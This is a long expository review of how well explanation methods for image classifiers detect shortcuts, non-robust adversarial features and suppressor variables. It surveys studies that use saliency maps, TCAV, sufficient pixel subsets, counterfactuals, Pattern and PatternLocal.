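In most of these studies, somebody knew or guessed what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help when nobody does. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a stripe pattern, and a blurred background, and each appeared with one class during training.

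Adebayo and colleagues checked that a classifier used a shortcut by adding the tag, stripes or blur to images it had put in other classes and counting how often its output changed to the shortcut's class. They treated the classifier as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time. For normal classifiers, the rate had to stay below 10% for every shortcut and every class. They could then compare the explanations of classifiers they knew to be good or bad.

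Saliency maps were compared using a standard measure of how alike two images look, with scores of 0.2 to 0.4 counted as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. On the hand X-rays, when the tag was in the picture and the classifier relied on it, the maps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, so a person who suspected the tag could have confirmed that the classifier relied on it. All the methods did poorly on the blur, even when the person running the test knew about it.

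The maps also produced false positives. When a normal classifier, which ignored the tag, received a tagged image, its maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map of a classifier that relied on the tag. For the dogs, they scored 0.73 to 0.81. A bright tag on a saliency map therefore doesn't prove that the classifier used it. In real data, a bright patch away from the object could also be a suppressor, which improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

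Adebayo and colleagues compared good and bad classifiers' maps for images without the shortcut, to imitate the case in which nobody knows about it. Similar maps would give no warning that a classifier was bad. For the tagged hand X-rays, one method's maps were highly similar, at 0.75, but the other three methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which is quite different on the paper's scale. However, an auditor normally has only one classifier's maps and no good classifier's maps to compare them with, and these maps would not identify the tag as the shortcut.

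Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model. Some saw saliency maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced an output, and some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. A control group saw only the outputs.

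| Median rating of a classifier that relies on a shortcut | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the bad classifier. People who saw explanations without knowing about shortcuts rated it 3 rather than 4, so the explanations may have made them more cautious, but not enough to reject it. TCAV's success fits its design, because someone has to think of a concept before TCAV can test for it.

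Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues objected in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In one check, heatmaps of pure noise scored nearly the same as ideal heatmaps. They proposed a different test. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained another network to tell from a single explanation whether the classifier relied on the shortcut, and tested it on classifiers that were not used to train it.

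On a dataset of simple shapes, the network was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. With heatmaps for images of the shortcut's class that lacked the shortcut, it was still right 84% to 90% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain much information about shortcuts, in a form that people often cannot see.

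This answers part of the objection from Adebayo and colleagues, but it would not help most auditors yet. The network learned from the explanations of 140 classifiers that Cardozo and colleagues had already sorted into good and bad, and anyone who could build such a collection for a real shortcut would already know what the shortcut was.

The horse tags fit these results better than they first seem to. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not know about the tags either, but the pictures they examined contained them, and each tag was a small, separate, easily recognizable object. They could also compare two classifiers on the same picture, and they ruled out a false alarm by cutting out the tag. If the shortcut had been a blurred background, or if their sample had contained no tagged pictures, they would have had much less evidence.

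### Better maps without better classifiers

Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that a classifier with a sensible saliency map will work well elsewhere. They had started their study with this assumption, which is common among people who use saliency maps to look for shortcuts. Using X-rays on which experts had marked the region that matters for the diagnosis, they tried several ways of training a network to ignore everything outside that region. They measured the overlap between the brightest part of the saliency map and the marked region, as a share of the total area the two cover. The table shows some of the results for pneumonia, with the direction of the beam reversed between training and testing.

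| Training method | AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scramble the pixels outside the marked region | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalize differences between the network's internal response to the full image and to the scrambled one | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalize attribution outside the marked region | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The classifier did no better than chance when trained with the method that produced the best maps, and the method that produced the best classifier made the maps slightly worse. Better maps tended to accompany better classifiers on the images of crosses and boxes, but Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship in the real X-rays. Even with the crosses, a network trained only on images with the box scrambled could classify correctly while its saliency maps still highlighted the box.

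One possible reason is that a network can learn a pattern inside the marked region and then respond to similar patterns outside it. A shortcut can also lie inside the region, where no map would look suspicious. The samples were small and the reversals extreme, so the relationship might be stronger under milder conditions. The average maps did show that networks that had learned the hospital shortcut relied more on the shoulders than networks that had not, but again only when the two were compared.

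### A test at new hospitals in 2026

These tests of explanations all date from 2022 or earlier. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran a much larger test of what saliency maps can do in practice. They trained a DenseNet-121, the design DeGrave and colleagues had used, and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on X-rays from an American hospital. They tested both on other X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a given finding was present.

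Neither network's performance dropped as sharply as the COVID-19 classifiers' had. On the findings recorded in both places, DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were probably better. Its training images with and without each finding came from the same hospital, so it could not have learned to tell two sources apart. It may still have learned other shortcuts, including ones that also work at the new hospitals.

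A large drop in detection at a new hospital is not always a sign of a shortcut. At Stanford, for example, DenseNet-121 detected only 0.8% of the cases of fluid in the lung tissue, compared with 42.4% at the original hospital. It still ranked the X-rays well, with an AUC above 0.82, but the cutoff that Chapagai and colleagues had set at the original hospital was wrong for Stanford.

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a saliency map could warn a doctor about a wrong output. This is narrower than asking whether it reveals a shortcut, since classifiers make mistakes for many reasons, but in both cases people usually hope that the map will look wrong when the classifier has used the wrong thing. On the Stanford images that radiologists had also marked, the brightest point of the map was inside the correct region for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer, compared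 with 88.8% for radiologists.

They then measured each map's concentration on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false, depending on the network and the hospital, so there were many errors to detect. At the original hospital, concentration on the chest was no better than guessing at separating DenseNet-121's correct findings from its false ones, with an AUC of 0.48. The network's confidence had an AUC of 0.65. Combining the two did not help by any useful amount at any hospital.

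At the original hospital, among findings with the same confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest had slightly more errors, so a warning system built there treated such maps as a bad sign. This made its warnings worse in Hanoi, where findings with such maps had fewer errors. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from a different mix of findings, not from a change in how the maps related to errors for each kind of finding.

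They did not test how radiologists would use the maps, and other ways of summarizing a map might do better. Neither network is a vision-language model, so the results do not cover general-purpose systems that read images along with text. But a sensible map is of little help in judging whether an output is right, because when DenseNet-121 wrongly reports a finding with high confidence, it has usually responded to something in the chest, just as it does when it is right.

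## Patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see

Snow, source tags and blue padding are easy to recognize once someone points them out. Classifiers also respond to patterns that people cannot see, or can see but cannot connect with the class. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier return the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a network classified a photograph of a panda as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after the pixels were changed in a way people cannot detect.

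An attacker who can inspect the classifier's calculation can work out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the output for the wrong class. The attacker then makes many small changes in those directions, up to a fixed limit for each pixel. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives 4/255 as a common limit, which is 4 of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values.

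Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, define the usual attack by two conditions: the classifier's output changes, and people do not notice the change to the image, so the true class stays the same. As with the desert cow, we can explain the output but not why the animal is a gibbon, because it isn't one. A person can at least see the sand in the cow photograph and recognize it as evidence of a camel, whereas nothing a person can see in the altered photograph favors a gibbon.

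An explanation in terms of visible features can be badly wrong when a classifier responds to patterns that people cannot see. *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained to predict a bird's attributes from a classifier's internal features. For a photograph of a painted bunting, the model predicted a red belly and a blue head. After an adversarial attack, the classifier returned "herring gull" and the model predicted a white belly and a white head. These attributes matched the classifier's new output but not the photograph, which still showed a bird with a red belly.

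### Training on pictures that look mislabeled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the patterns that adversarial examples exploit carry information about the classes. Many researchers had thought these patterns were random quirks that a network picked up from its training images. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

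They first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training image, they picked a target class, changed the image slightly so that the classifier returned that class, and recorded the target as the image's new label. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat" although it still looked like an ordinary dog photograph. They then trained a new classifier on only these images and labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their original labels.

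One version of the experiment used random targets, and the other used a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labeled "cat".

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from the reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with original labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with target labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

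Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible content of the training pictures had almost nothing to do with their labels, although the researcher Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaked into them. This leak can't explain the result with the fixed rule. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will wrongly return "cat" for the dogs in the test. The new classifier could get 43.7% right only by learning from the faint changes. The changes that made the first classifier return "cat" must therefore resemble something in ordinary photographs of cats.

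Eric Wallace objected that information was leaking from one classifier to another. The first classifier had learned from correct labels and had determined the changes to the photographs, so those changes could pass on what it had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the invisible patterns could have carried the information. Their reply is convincing evidence that the patterns predict the class, because the test photographs were unaltered, but it doesn't settle where the patterns come from.

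The relabeling experiment shows that many adversarial changes contain predictive patterns, but some do not. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that do not use predictive features "adversarial bugs" and treats them separately. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that a major cause of adversarial examples may be that the network stores more features than it can keep separate, so they interfere with one another. Its evidence comes from toy models and one small image network.

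### Why a faint pattern can outweigh a visible one

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means it tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an opponent makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that is not robust is called non-robust.

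They also analyze two classes whose features follow bell curves. If the features are independent, the ideal classifier gives each one a weight equal to its average divided by its variance, so a faint feature that hardly varies can have a very large weight. Suppose a visible feature averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint one averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are

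visible feature: 1 / 1² = 1

faint feature: 0.1 / 0.05² = 40

and the average score for a cow is 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. If an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.2, the visible feature falls to 0.8, which is hardly different, but the faint one falls to −0.1. The average score is now 0.8 − 4 = −3.2, and the classifier returns "camel" for most cows.

| | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy after the attack |
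|---|---|---|
| Ideal classifier, using both features | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| Classifier using only the visible feature | 84.1% | 78.8% |

Ordinary training favors the first classifier because it is more accurate on the images in the dataset. Adversarial training favors the second because it makes the worst allowed change to each training image before computing the loss, so a feature that an attacker can reverse no longer helps. The example exaggerates the drop in accuracy, but Buckner reports that removing non-robust features from real training images also made networks somewhat less accurate on natural photographs. Ilyas and colleagues note that in some settings a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust, yet ordinary training will not find it.

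Adversarial training also makes explanations look better. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* finds that, on a set of organ images, a robust model's saliency maps are more stable and more anatomically meaningful than an ordinary model's. Gulshad and colleagues attacked a robust network and found that when it still classified a bird correctly, the attributes it predicted also fit the true class.

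But the robust network is a different classifier, so explaining it doesn't explain the ordinary one. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. An explanation method that smooths away the noise may produce a nicer picture, but it hides features the classifier uses. On this view, anyone who wants explanations people can understand has to start with how the classifier is trained.

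### Classifiers that need only a few pixels

Adversarial examples are altered pictures, so they don't show whether classifiers also use meaningless-looking patterns in unaltered ones. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for such patterns by hiding most of each picture and leaving the remaining pixels unchanged.

They searched for sufficient input subsets. A set of pixels S in an image x is sufficient for class c when f_c(x_S) ≥ τ, where f_c is the classifier's probability for class c, x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by an average value, and τ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.99. The set must also be minimal, with no unnecessary pixels. In *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) define an explanation of a classifier's output in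 nearly the same way, and note that one image can have several such sets.

A program removed pixels from CIFAR-10 images step by step, each time choosing those whose removal reduced a neural network's confidence least. On average, the networks needed less than 5% of the pixels to predict a class with at least 99% confidence. An ImageNet network needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence.

Carter and colleagues then kept only the last 5% of pixels remaining in each CIFAR-10 image after this process. The table shows the results for one network design, ResNet18, and for people. Four people classified masked versions of a sample of 100 images, and the figure for people on full images comes from earlier research.

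| | Full images | Selected 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on full images | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| New networks trained only on selected pixels | Not reported | 95.0% |
| People | About 94% | 19.2% |

The people did better than guessing, probably because a few blue pixels suggest an airplane, a ship or a bird. New networks trained and tested on a random 5% of pixels scored 51%.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which means that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people. In some ImageNet pictures, the selected pixels did show ordinary background shortcuts, such as the plate and table around a pizza or the bamboo around a panda. But nobody can say what the scattered dots in the CIFAR-10 images show.

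The way the pixels were selected makes these results harder to interpret. A program chose them using a trained network, so their positions may reveal which class that network returned. A new network could learn from the positions instead of from any pattern in the photographs. This might explain why other networks trained on full images scored only 26% to 29% on pixels that one ResNet18 had selected. Carter and colleagues' explanation is that the photographs contain many different patterns that predict the class, and each network learns its own. They also found that networks of other designs could be trained on the selected pixels, but those networks could have learned from the positions too.

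A sufficient set may also stop being sufficient when the rest of the image is visible. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, define an explanation relative to a set of contexts. The chosen features must guarantee the output in all of these contexts, and at least one of these features must belong to a cause, meaning a group of features that would have changed the output if they had been different. Carter and colleagues tested each set in only one context, with everything else masked. A patch of sand may be enough for "camel" when the rest of the picture is gray, but not when the rest shows a meadow.

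Still, the networks were confident about pictures in which people could recognize almost nothing, and this finding does not depend on how the new networks learned. Carter and colleagues found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 network made robust by adversarial training. Combining several networks, or hiding random pixels during training and testing, made the sufficient sets larger.

### Pictures changed into another class

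People often explain an output by saying what would have changed it. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan application that the lender would have accepted if the applicant had earned more. For a classifier, the equivalent is a counterfactual image, a changed version of the original picture that gets a different output. A person compares the two pictures to see what made the difference.

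Searching only for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's output usually produces an adversarial example. This is a correct counterfactual, because the output does change, but the two images look the same to a person, who learns nothing from comparing them.

Turning a picture of a cow into a picture of a camel takes much larger changes, including adding a hump, lengthening the neck and changing the head. Turning the cow itself into a camel may be impossible, since no change to its body would give it a camel's ancestors. The distance between two images is therefore a poor guide to the distance between two kinds of thing. The horned viper and the sidewinder are another example of this.

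To get visible and realistic changes, researchers can use a generative model, which is a network that has learned from many images to produce new ones like them. In one design, the generator G turns a list of numbers z into an image. The search begins with numbers that reproduce the original image x and looks for new numbers z′ that minimize

L(f(G(z′)), t) + λ · d(G(z′), x)

The first term is the loss for the target class t, so it falls as the classifier f comes closer to returning t. The second term measures how far the new image is from the original, and λ sets its weight. Since every candidate comes from the generator, the result tends to look like a photograph rather than a photograph with added noise.

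The realism comes from the generator's own training images. Suppose a classifier responds only to sand, and a person asks the generator to change a picture of a cow in a meadow so that the classifier calls it a camel. If most deserts in the generator's training images contained camels, the generator may not easily draw a desert without also giving the animal a hump. The new picture shows a humped animal on sand, and the classifier returns "camel". The person concludes that the classifier responds to humps, but the hump came from the generator's training, and the classifier would have returned "camel" for a cow on the same sand.

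DeGrave and colleagues used a second network to alter chest X-rays. The altered images have this problem because the network changed the lungs and the lettering together. Swapping only the letters by hand gave better evidence.

A generator can also leave its own traces in an image. Buckner describes the checkerboard patterns that early generators produced because of how they enlarged images. Those patterns were easy to see, but a classifier could also respond to a fainter trace while a person looking at the picture attributes the change in its output to the hump. One check is to pass the original image through the generator without asking for a new class. If the classifier's output changes anyway, the visible edits cannot be the whole explanation.

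### Real structure or artifacts

A pattern that people cannot see may predict the class in new photographs without being a property of the animals. Suppose a faint texture separates cows from camels. It might come from their hair, which could teach a zoologist something, or from the cameras or file compression that different photographers used. The source tags on horse pictures were a more obvious example of a pattern that came from the photographers. Ilyas and colleagues could not distinguish these two cases in their experiment, because their test images came from the same collections as their training images.

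Buckner argues that such a pattern could be an artifact, which is a regular pattern that the instrument produces when it interacts with the world, and that researchers have wrongly assumed it must be either signal or noise. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light is coming from but is not part of the scene. Similarly, while Buckner lived in Germany, he had migraine auras only when cycling through a particular forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

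Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern because people cannot see it. Many birds have four kinds of color receptor, where most people have three, and they see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts are real and may matter for choosing a mate. Human perception evolved to help our ancestors survive, so we have no reason to expect it to detect every difference between classes. He compares this to protein folding, where networks have outperformed earlier models, and speculates that they may be using complex patterns spread over the whole molecule.

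In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) offer evidence that non-robust features are not real features. They reasoned that real features should be useful however a network learns. They made one version of CIFAR-10 that contained only the features of a robust network, and another that contained only those of an ordinary network. They trained networks on each version in four ways, one with labels and three without, including filling in hidden patches and restoring noisy images. They then gave a simple classifier what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy it would have had with normal training images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for the robust features and 0.31 for the non-robust ones.

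This suggests that non-robust features are closely tied to training with labels. But a network that learns to fill in hidden patches may ignore a faint pattern because it makes little difference to the finished patch, even if the pattern comes from the animal. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained without labels on the robust features were not very robust, so the two groups of features may be less distinct than their names suggest.

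Both kinds of pattern may well exist. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes some non-robust features as small patterns that look meaningless by themselves but are connected to features people would recognize. Others respond to artifacts in the dataset and have no such connection. Buckner proposes looking for the same pattern with very different methods and testing whether intervening on it changes anything else in the world.

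*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extends the question to medicine, where a pattern that doctors cannot see could be a sign of disease or a trace of the scanner. Such patterns are also a risk when nobody is attacking the classifier. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and concludes that non-robust features mislead the standard models on these images. A pattern that helps on average can therefore cause errors on particular images, and a person looking at one of them would not see the cause.

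## Features that help the classifier but say nothing about the class

Sand, source tags and faint textures all correlate with the label, at least in the dataset where the classifier learned them, but a classifier can also benefit from a feature that doesn't. Suppose a zoo photographs its cows and camels in front of the same gray wall, and the camels have lighter coats. How bright a coat looks depends on both the animal and the light, so a cow in full sun may look as pale as a camel under cloud. The wall is equally bright, on average, behind both animals, and nobody could tell a cow from a camel from the wall alone. But the wall's brightness shows how strong the light was, so a classifier that compares the coat with the wall can correct for the light and will be right more often than one that uses only the coat.

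The wall's brightness is therefore a suppressor, since it is unrelated to the class but the classifier can use it to cancel noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives lighting, weather and objects that cover part of the animal as possible suppressors in images. A saliency map for the zoo's classifier may highlight the wall, and a viewer would probably suspect a shortcut like the sand, which was evidence of a camel, at least in the dataset. But the wall is not evidence of either animal.

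Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. If 15% of patients have diabetes, a reading of 125 makes diabetes almost certain in a patient who ate nothing (C = 0) and almost rules it out after a large breakfast (C = 100). For any given reading, a higher C lowers the probability of diabetes, so an attribution method may give C a negative score. A reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes, although the two are independent in this example.

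### Two features worked through

Haufe and colleagues' Example A has the same structure as the zoo photographs. Let Y be +1 for a camel and −1 for a cow, with equal probability. The coat's brightness X1 and the wall's brightness X2, both measured from their averages, are

X1 = Y + H1

X2 = H2

The noise terms H1 and H2 follow bell curves and are independent of Y. In one setting in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), their variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and their correlation is 0.8. In the zoo example, they are correlated because the same light falls on the coat and the wall.

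Because of this correlation, X2 gives an estimate of the noise in X1. The best estimate is 0.8 × √0.8 / √0.5 ≈ 1.01 times X2. The best classifier subtracts it from X1 and returns "camel" if the result is positive. If we scale the two weights so that their squares add up to 1, the classifier computes

0.70·X1 − 0.71·X2

The wall has a slightly larger weight than the coat, even though only the coat carries information about the class. Wilming and colleagues note that in other settings the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's. Keeping only the highest-scoring features would therefore not remove the suppressor.

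With X1 alone, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.89, and a classifier is right about 87% of the time. Subtracting the estimate reduces the noise's variance from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.29 and its standard deviation to 0.54, which raises the accuracy to about 97%.

### Why the removal test credits the wall

A common test of faithfulness is to remove a feature with a high score and check whether the classifier gets worse. The table shows what happens to the best classifier in Example A.

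| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 97% |
| X1, with X2 set to 0 | 87% |
| X1, with the values of X2 shuffled between images | 81% |
| X2, with X1 set to 0 | 50% |

Removing X2 lowers the classifier's accuracy, and shuffling it lowers accuracy further, because the classifier then corrects each coat for the light in some other photograph. In both cases, an explanation that marks the wall as important passes the test. Wilming and colleagues point out that the size of the drop could itself serve as an attribution score, which would also mark the suppressor as important. The test is a reasonable check on whether the classifier needs the wall, but it does not show that the wall is independent of the class.

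### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues separate the two with a formal condition called the statistical association property. A feature attribution method has this property if it gives a feature a non-zero score only when that feature is statistically associated with the target, meaning that the class probabilities depend on the feature's value. A method that gives X2 a non-zero score in Example A doesn't have the property.

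The condition doesn't require a method to assign importance to every feature associated with the label. It also allows a method to assign importance to shortcuts, such as a source tag, because the tag is associated with the label "horse" in the dataset. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient for the intended uses of attributions.

Many popular methods fail it. When the classifier is a weighted sum, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and methods based on the gradient (how fast the output changes as a feature changes) all return the classifier's weights or something proportional to them. In Example A they therefore give the wall about as much importance as the coat. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, also fails. So do the two removal tests in the table and partial dependence plots, which show the average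 output for each value of a feature. Most versions of Shapley values, which divide the output among the features, fail as well.

Counterfactuals have the same problem. For an image with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, the nearest point at which the classifier's output changes is X1 = 0.51 and X2 = 0.50. A person who read this as an explanation of what distinguishes cows from camels would conclude that brightening the wall matters as much as darkening the coat.

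The property has its own weakness because it considers one feature at a time. Suppose two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the class depends on whether they differ. Neither feature alone predicts the class, so a method with the property would have to give both zero, even though together they determine the class. Martin and Haufe make a similar objection to scoring each feature by itself. Their alternative uses a diagram of which variables cause which, and assigns a suppressor's help to the feature it corrects, so breakfast gets zero and glucose gets the credit. This requires variables that keep the same meaning throughout the dataset, but the same pixel may show coat in one photograph and wall in the next.

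### The Pattern method

In 2014, Haufe and other researchers proposed a method called Pattern for classifiers that compute a weighted sum. It scores each feature by its covariance with the classifier's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across the data. In Example A, the covariance of H1 and H2 is 0.51 and the variance of X2 is 0.50, so the wall's score is

0.70 × 0.51 − 0.71 × 0.50 ≈ 0

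Stronger light raises the classifier's output through its effect on the coat and lowers it by the same amount through its effect on the wall. The coat's score is 0.91 because the coat also varies with the class.

A few other methods also give X2 zero in this example. Wilming and colleagues note that all of them use the statistics of the training data, whereas a method that uses only the classifier can't detect that the two brightnesses are correlated.

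However, Pattern gives the wall zero only because this classifier cancels the light as well as possible. Suppose a worse classifier ignores the wall and returns X1. Its output still varies with the light, and its covariance with X2 is 0.51. Pattern would then give the wall a nonzero value, even though this classifier doesn't use the wall and the wall is unrelated to the class. Haufe and colleagues say that Pattern and its extensions have the statistical association property under well-defined conditions, and this example requires, among other conditions, a nearly optimal classifier.

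### Images with known answers

Nobody knows exactly which pixels in an ordinary photograph carry information about the class, so researchers make artificial images where this is known. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) did this for classifiers that compute a weighted sum. They found that most of the explanation methods they tested could not distinguish important features from suppressors.

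Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to neural networks in *XAI-TRIS*. They made sets of 40,000 small images by combining T-shaped and L-shaped blocks with a background. In the simplest set, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right. In a harder set, the shapes can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. In a third, every image has both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the same operation was used for both. No single pixel predicts the class in this set, but Clark and colleagues count the shapes' pixels as important because they used the shapes to define the classes.

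One type of background was random noise with independent pixels, and another was smoothed noise, in which neighboring pixels resemble each other. With smoothed noise, a pixel just outside a smoothed shape roughly matches the background under the shape, so the classifier can use that pixel to subtract the background. This makes the pixel a suppressor, like the wall.

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on three types of classifier. They measured what share of the attribution fell on the shapes, and how far the rest would have to move to reach them. Smoothing the background made most methods do worse. On the smoothed backgrounds, an edge-marking filter with no access to the classifier beat nearly all the methods on the moving shapes and the third set. PatternNet, which extends Pattern to neural networks, did well on the simplest set and best of all on the third, where both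 shapes are always in the same places. It was weaker on most of the other non-linear problems.

The edge filter's success should be interpreted cautiously. Clark and colleagues concede that the moving shapes were unusually easy to see, which helps a filter that looks for edges. The scoring also counts any attribution to the background as an error, even when the classifier uses the background to remove noise. The benchmark measures how well a method finds the pixels that carry information about the class, so a low score could mean either that the method misreported what the classifier uses or that it reported it correctly.

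### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, combined Pattern with LIME. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with the weighted sum that LIME fits for one image. It then scores each feature by its covariance with the sum's output across the training images, divided by that output's variance, giving more weight to training images that resemble the one being explained.

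One example uses three features, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. The class depends on whether the signals s1 and s2 have the same sign. Since d is noise, x3 is a suppressor. The best classifier computes (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2. When s1 = 1 and s2 = 2, the gradient is proportional to (2, 1, −1), so a gradient method credits x3. PatternLocal instead uses the covariance of x3 with 2·x1 + x2 − x3. This is the variance of d multiplied by 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so PatternLocal gives x3 no credit.

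This cancellation depends on the correlations between the features, and those correlations depend on the width of the neighborhood. If PatternLocal counted only training examples almost identical to the image, the correlations would fade and x3 would get a score again.

On the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal clearly did better than the other methods for the moving shapes and the third set, except that edge filters matched or beat it on moving shapes with a smoothed background. In a separate test, Gjølbye and colleagues replaced independent noise with increasingly smoothed noise. PatternLocal's scores stayed stable while the other methods' scores got worse, as we would expect if it removes suppressors.

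The results were more mixed on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the class was the lesions' shape. The table shows the distance from the attribution to the lesions and the share of the attribution outside them. Lower is better for both. "Top scores" are those above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Distance, top scores | Outside lesions, all scores | Outside lesions, top scores |
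|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Edge filter (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than the edge filter when all scores were included. It came closest to the lesions when only the top scores were counted. Integrated gradients put a larger share inside the lesions, but that share varied widely from scan to scan. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the comparison of top scores more realistic because people usually look at the brightest patches.

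Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the settings of PatternLocal, LIME and some of the other methods against the known answers, which nobody has for real photographs. PatternLocal compares the same part of the image across the training set, so it works best on images with a standard layout, such as medical scans. They warn that it may fail on natural images, where an object such as a cow can appear anywhere.

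### A correct report of the classifier

A score for the wall can still be a correct report of what the classifier computes. The best classifier in Example A gives the wall's brightness a weight of −0.71, so changing that brightness in the image changes the output. A report that the wall plays no part would be false. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as a statement about cows and camels.

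Wilming and colleagues distinguish the features that influence a model's decision from the features associated with the target. They say that most saliency methods look for the first kind, and they worry that people read the results as the second. For example, a marker of some disease may have a different normal level in men and women, even though the disease is equally common in both. A good classifier corrects for the patient's sex, and a clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

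An auditor may have good reason to want the score, because a classifier that uses a suppressor can fail when conditions change. This is also true of shortcuts, but a suppressor is not a shortcut, because it doesn't predict the label. Suppose the zoo installs lamps that light the wall separately, so that the two brightnesses vary as much as before but independently. The classifier still subtracts the wall's brightness, and its accuracy falls to 81%, below the 87% of a classifier that never used the wall. An auditor who had only Pattern's score of zero would not have known about this risk.

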